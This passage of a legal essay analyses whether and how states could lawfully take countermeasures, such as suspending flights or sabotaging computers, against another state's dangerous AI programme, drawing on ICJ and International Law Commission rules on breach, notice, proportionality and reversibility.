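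Even if the law came to accept third-party countermeasures, a state that took one would have to meet at least the conditions that bind an injured state. In a 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a countermeasure must respond to a previous wrongful act and be directed against the state that committed it. Trying to build the world's most powerful AI system is not in itself wrongful. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen (2024) conclude that China's AI research would in most cases not be a prohibited intervention in American affairs, and so would not justify countermeasures.

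The legal argument therefore differs from the strategic one. If A regulated its laboratories well and was close to a decisive lead, C would have a strong motive for sabotage but no breach to respond to. C might have a legal complaint against a careless A that was far behind, but little reason to risk a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues are also concerned with prevention, whereas a countermeasure responds to a breach that has already occurred. C could take countermeasures before a disaster only if A's failure to regulate was already a breach, which is disputed. A state that could not show a breach might plead necessity, which needs no prior wrongful act but, as Kurosaki notes, requires a grave and imminent peril.

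The measure must also aim to make A comply. The International Law Commission described countermeasures as a form of inducement, not punishment, and they must end once the wrongdoer has met its obligations. Suspending flights until A passes a law on AI safety fits this description. Wrecking the program fits less well, because C would be removing the danger instead of persuading A to regulate it. If C acted in secret, A might not know that anyone wanted it to change its laws.

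Secrecy also conflicts with the rules on notice. Under Article 52, C would first have to call on A to comply, then announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. An exception for urgent measures needed to preserve a state's rights removes the duties to announce the decision and offer talks, but C would still have to call on A to comply first. The Commission had in mind a wrongdoer that would empty its bank accounts if warned. C could reasonably argue by analogy that A, if warned, would move its program out of reach. Some lawyers doubt that all these procedural rules are customary law, but a state that ignored them would be taking a further legal risk.

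Proportionality is harder to judge for states that have suffered no losses, such as C and D, because Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with "the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. C and D could cite a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over air services. France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the response, although it was more severe than the French restriction, because it also considered the importance of the principle at stake. Under this approach, a threat to human life would count for a great deal.

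Any countermeasure would still have to be proportionate. In the Danube case, Hungary had wrongly abandoned its part of the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The International Court of Justice held that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a resource the two countries had in common. It would probably also be disproportionate for C to permanently end A's ability to develop AI because A had failed to inspect one laboratory, especially if C could have achieved the same result by suspending a trade agreement.

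A state that can choose between several effective measures should also choose one it can undo. This duty is not absolute, but the Commission warned that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Temporarily interrupting a program would be easier to defend than destroying years of work.

Some acts are ruled out whatever A has done. The ban on force excludes an attack on a data centre, and perhaps a cyber operation with similar physical effects. Countermeasures also may not violate fundamental human rights, which would be a serious obstacle to disabling computers that A's hospitals also relied on. Nor does A's breach excuse C for violating the rights of other states. If A's company trained its system in State D, which has done nothing wrong, C would violate D's rights by interfering there. But a foreign company that incidentally lost business because A's AI service was unavailable would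 ordinarily have no claim under this body of law.

### What happens if the state is wrong

A state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the words of the International Law Commission. Suppose C's intelligence service reports that A has left a dangerous laboratory unregulated, and C disables the laboratory's computers. If A had in fact been inspecting the laboratory all along, C would be the wrongdoer. A would be an injured state, entitled to reparation and, if C refused to provide it, to take countermeasures of its own. C's honest belief would not excuse it, because the Commission's test is whether a breach actually occurred.

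C could also be wrong about the law, even if it is right about the facts. A court might find that A had no duty to regulate the laboratory, that A owed the duty only to B, or that non-injured states may not take countermeasures at all. Any of these findings would make C the wrongdoer. An injured state does not face the last of these risks.

In practice, A would not wait for a court. It would probably regard the sabotage as unprovoked and respond in kind, while C insisted that A had started the dispute. If both states had nuclear weapons, preventing escalation would be more urgent than deciding which state was legally injured first.

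### Vigilantism or duties that nobody enforces

Opponents of third-party countermeasures fear that letting every state punish breaches of duties owed to all would lead to vigilantism. Jackson and Paddeu quote the Finnish scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who warned that powerful states could create "a world order of their liking" by choosing which violations to enforce. While governments were discussing the 2001 articles, Brazil similarly argued that countermeasures increased the inequality between states.

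Supporters of third-party countermeasures fear that duties owed to all will mean little if nobody can enforce them. Courts and the UN Security Council can seldom act against the leading AI countries. If the breach injures no state and third-party countermeasures are banned, no state could take countermeasures.

Both fears are reasonable, but the fear of vigilantism seems stronger when the countermeasure is sabotage of an AI program. C is the state most able to disable A's program, but it competes with A and would gain from the program's failure. C would also be judging a rival on secret evidence. D has a better motive but almost no means to disable the program.

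There is a good case, however, for allowing non-injured states to take measures that are open and reversible, such as freezing funds or suspending flights, subject to the same independent finding of breach that an AI treaty should require. A mistake would cost A money for a while, and A could answer the accusation before much harm was done. The discarded draft of 2000 also required states acting together to cooperate, and that safeguard is worth keeping. Without it, fifty governments could each choose a modest response to the same breach and together do far more damage to A than any of them could justify alone.
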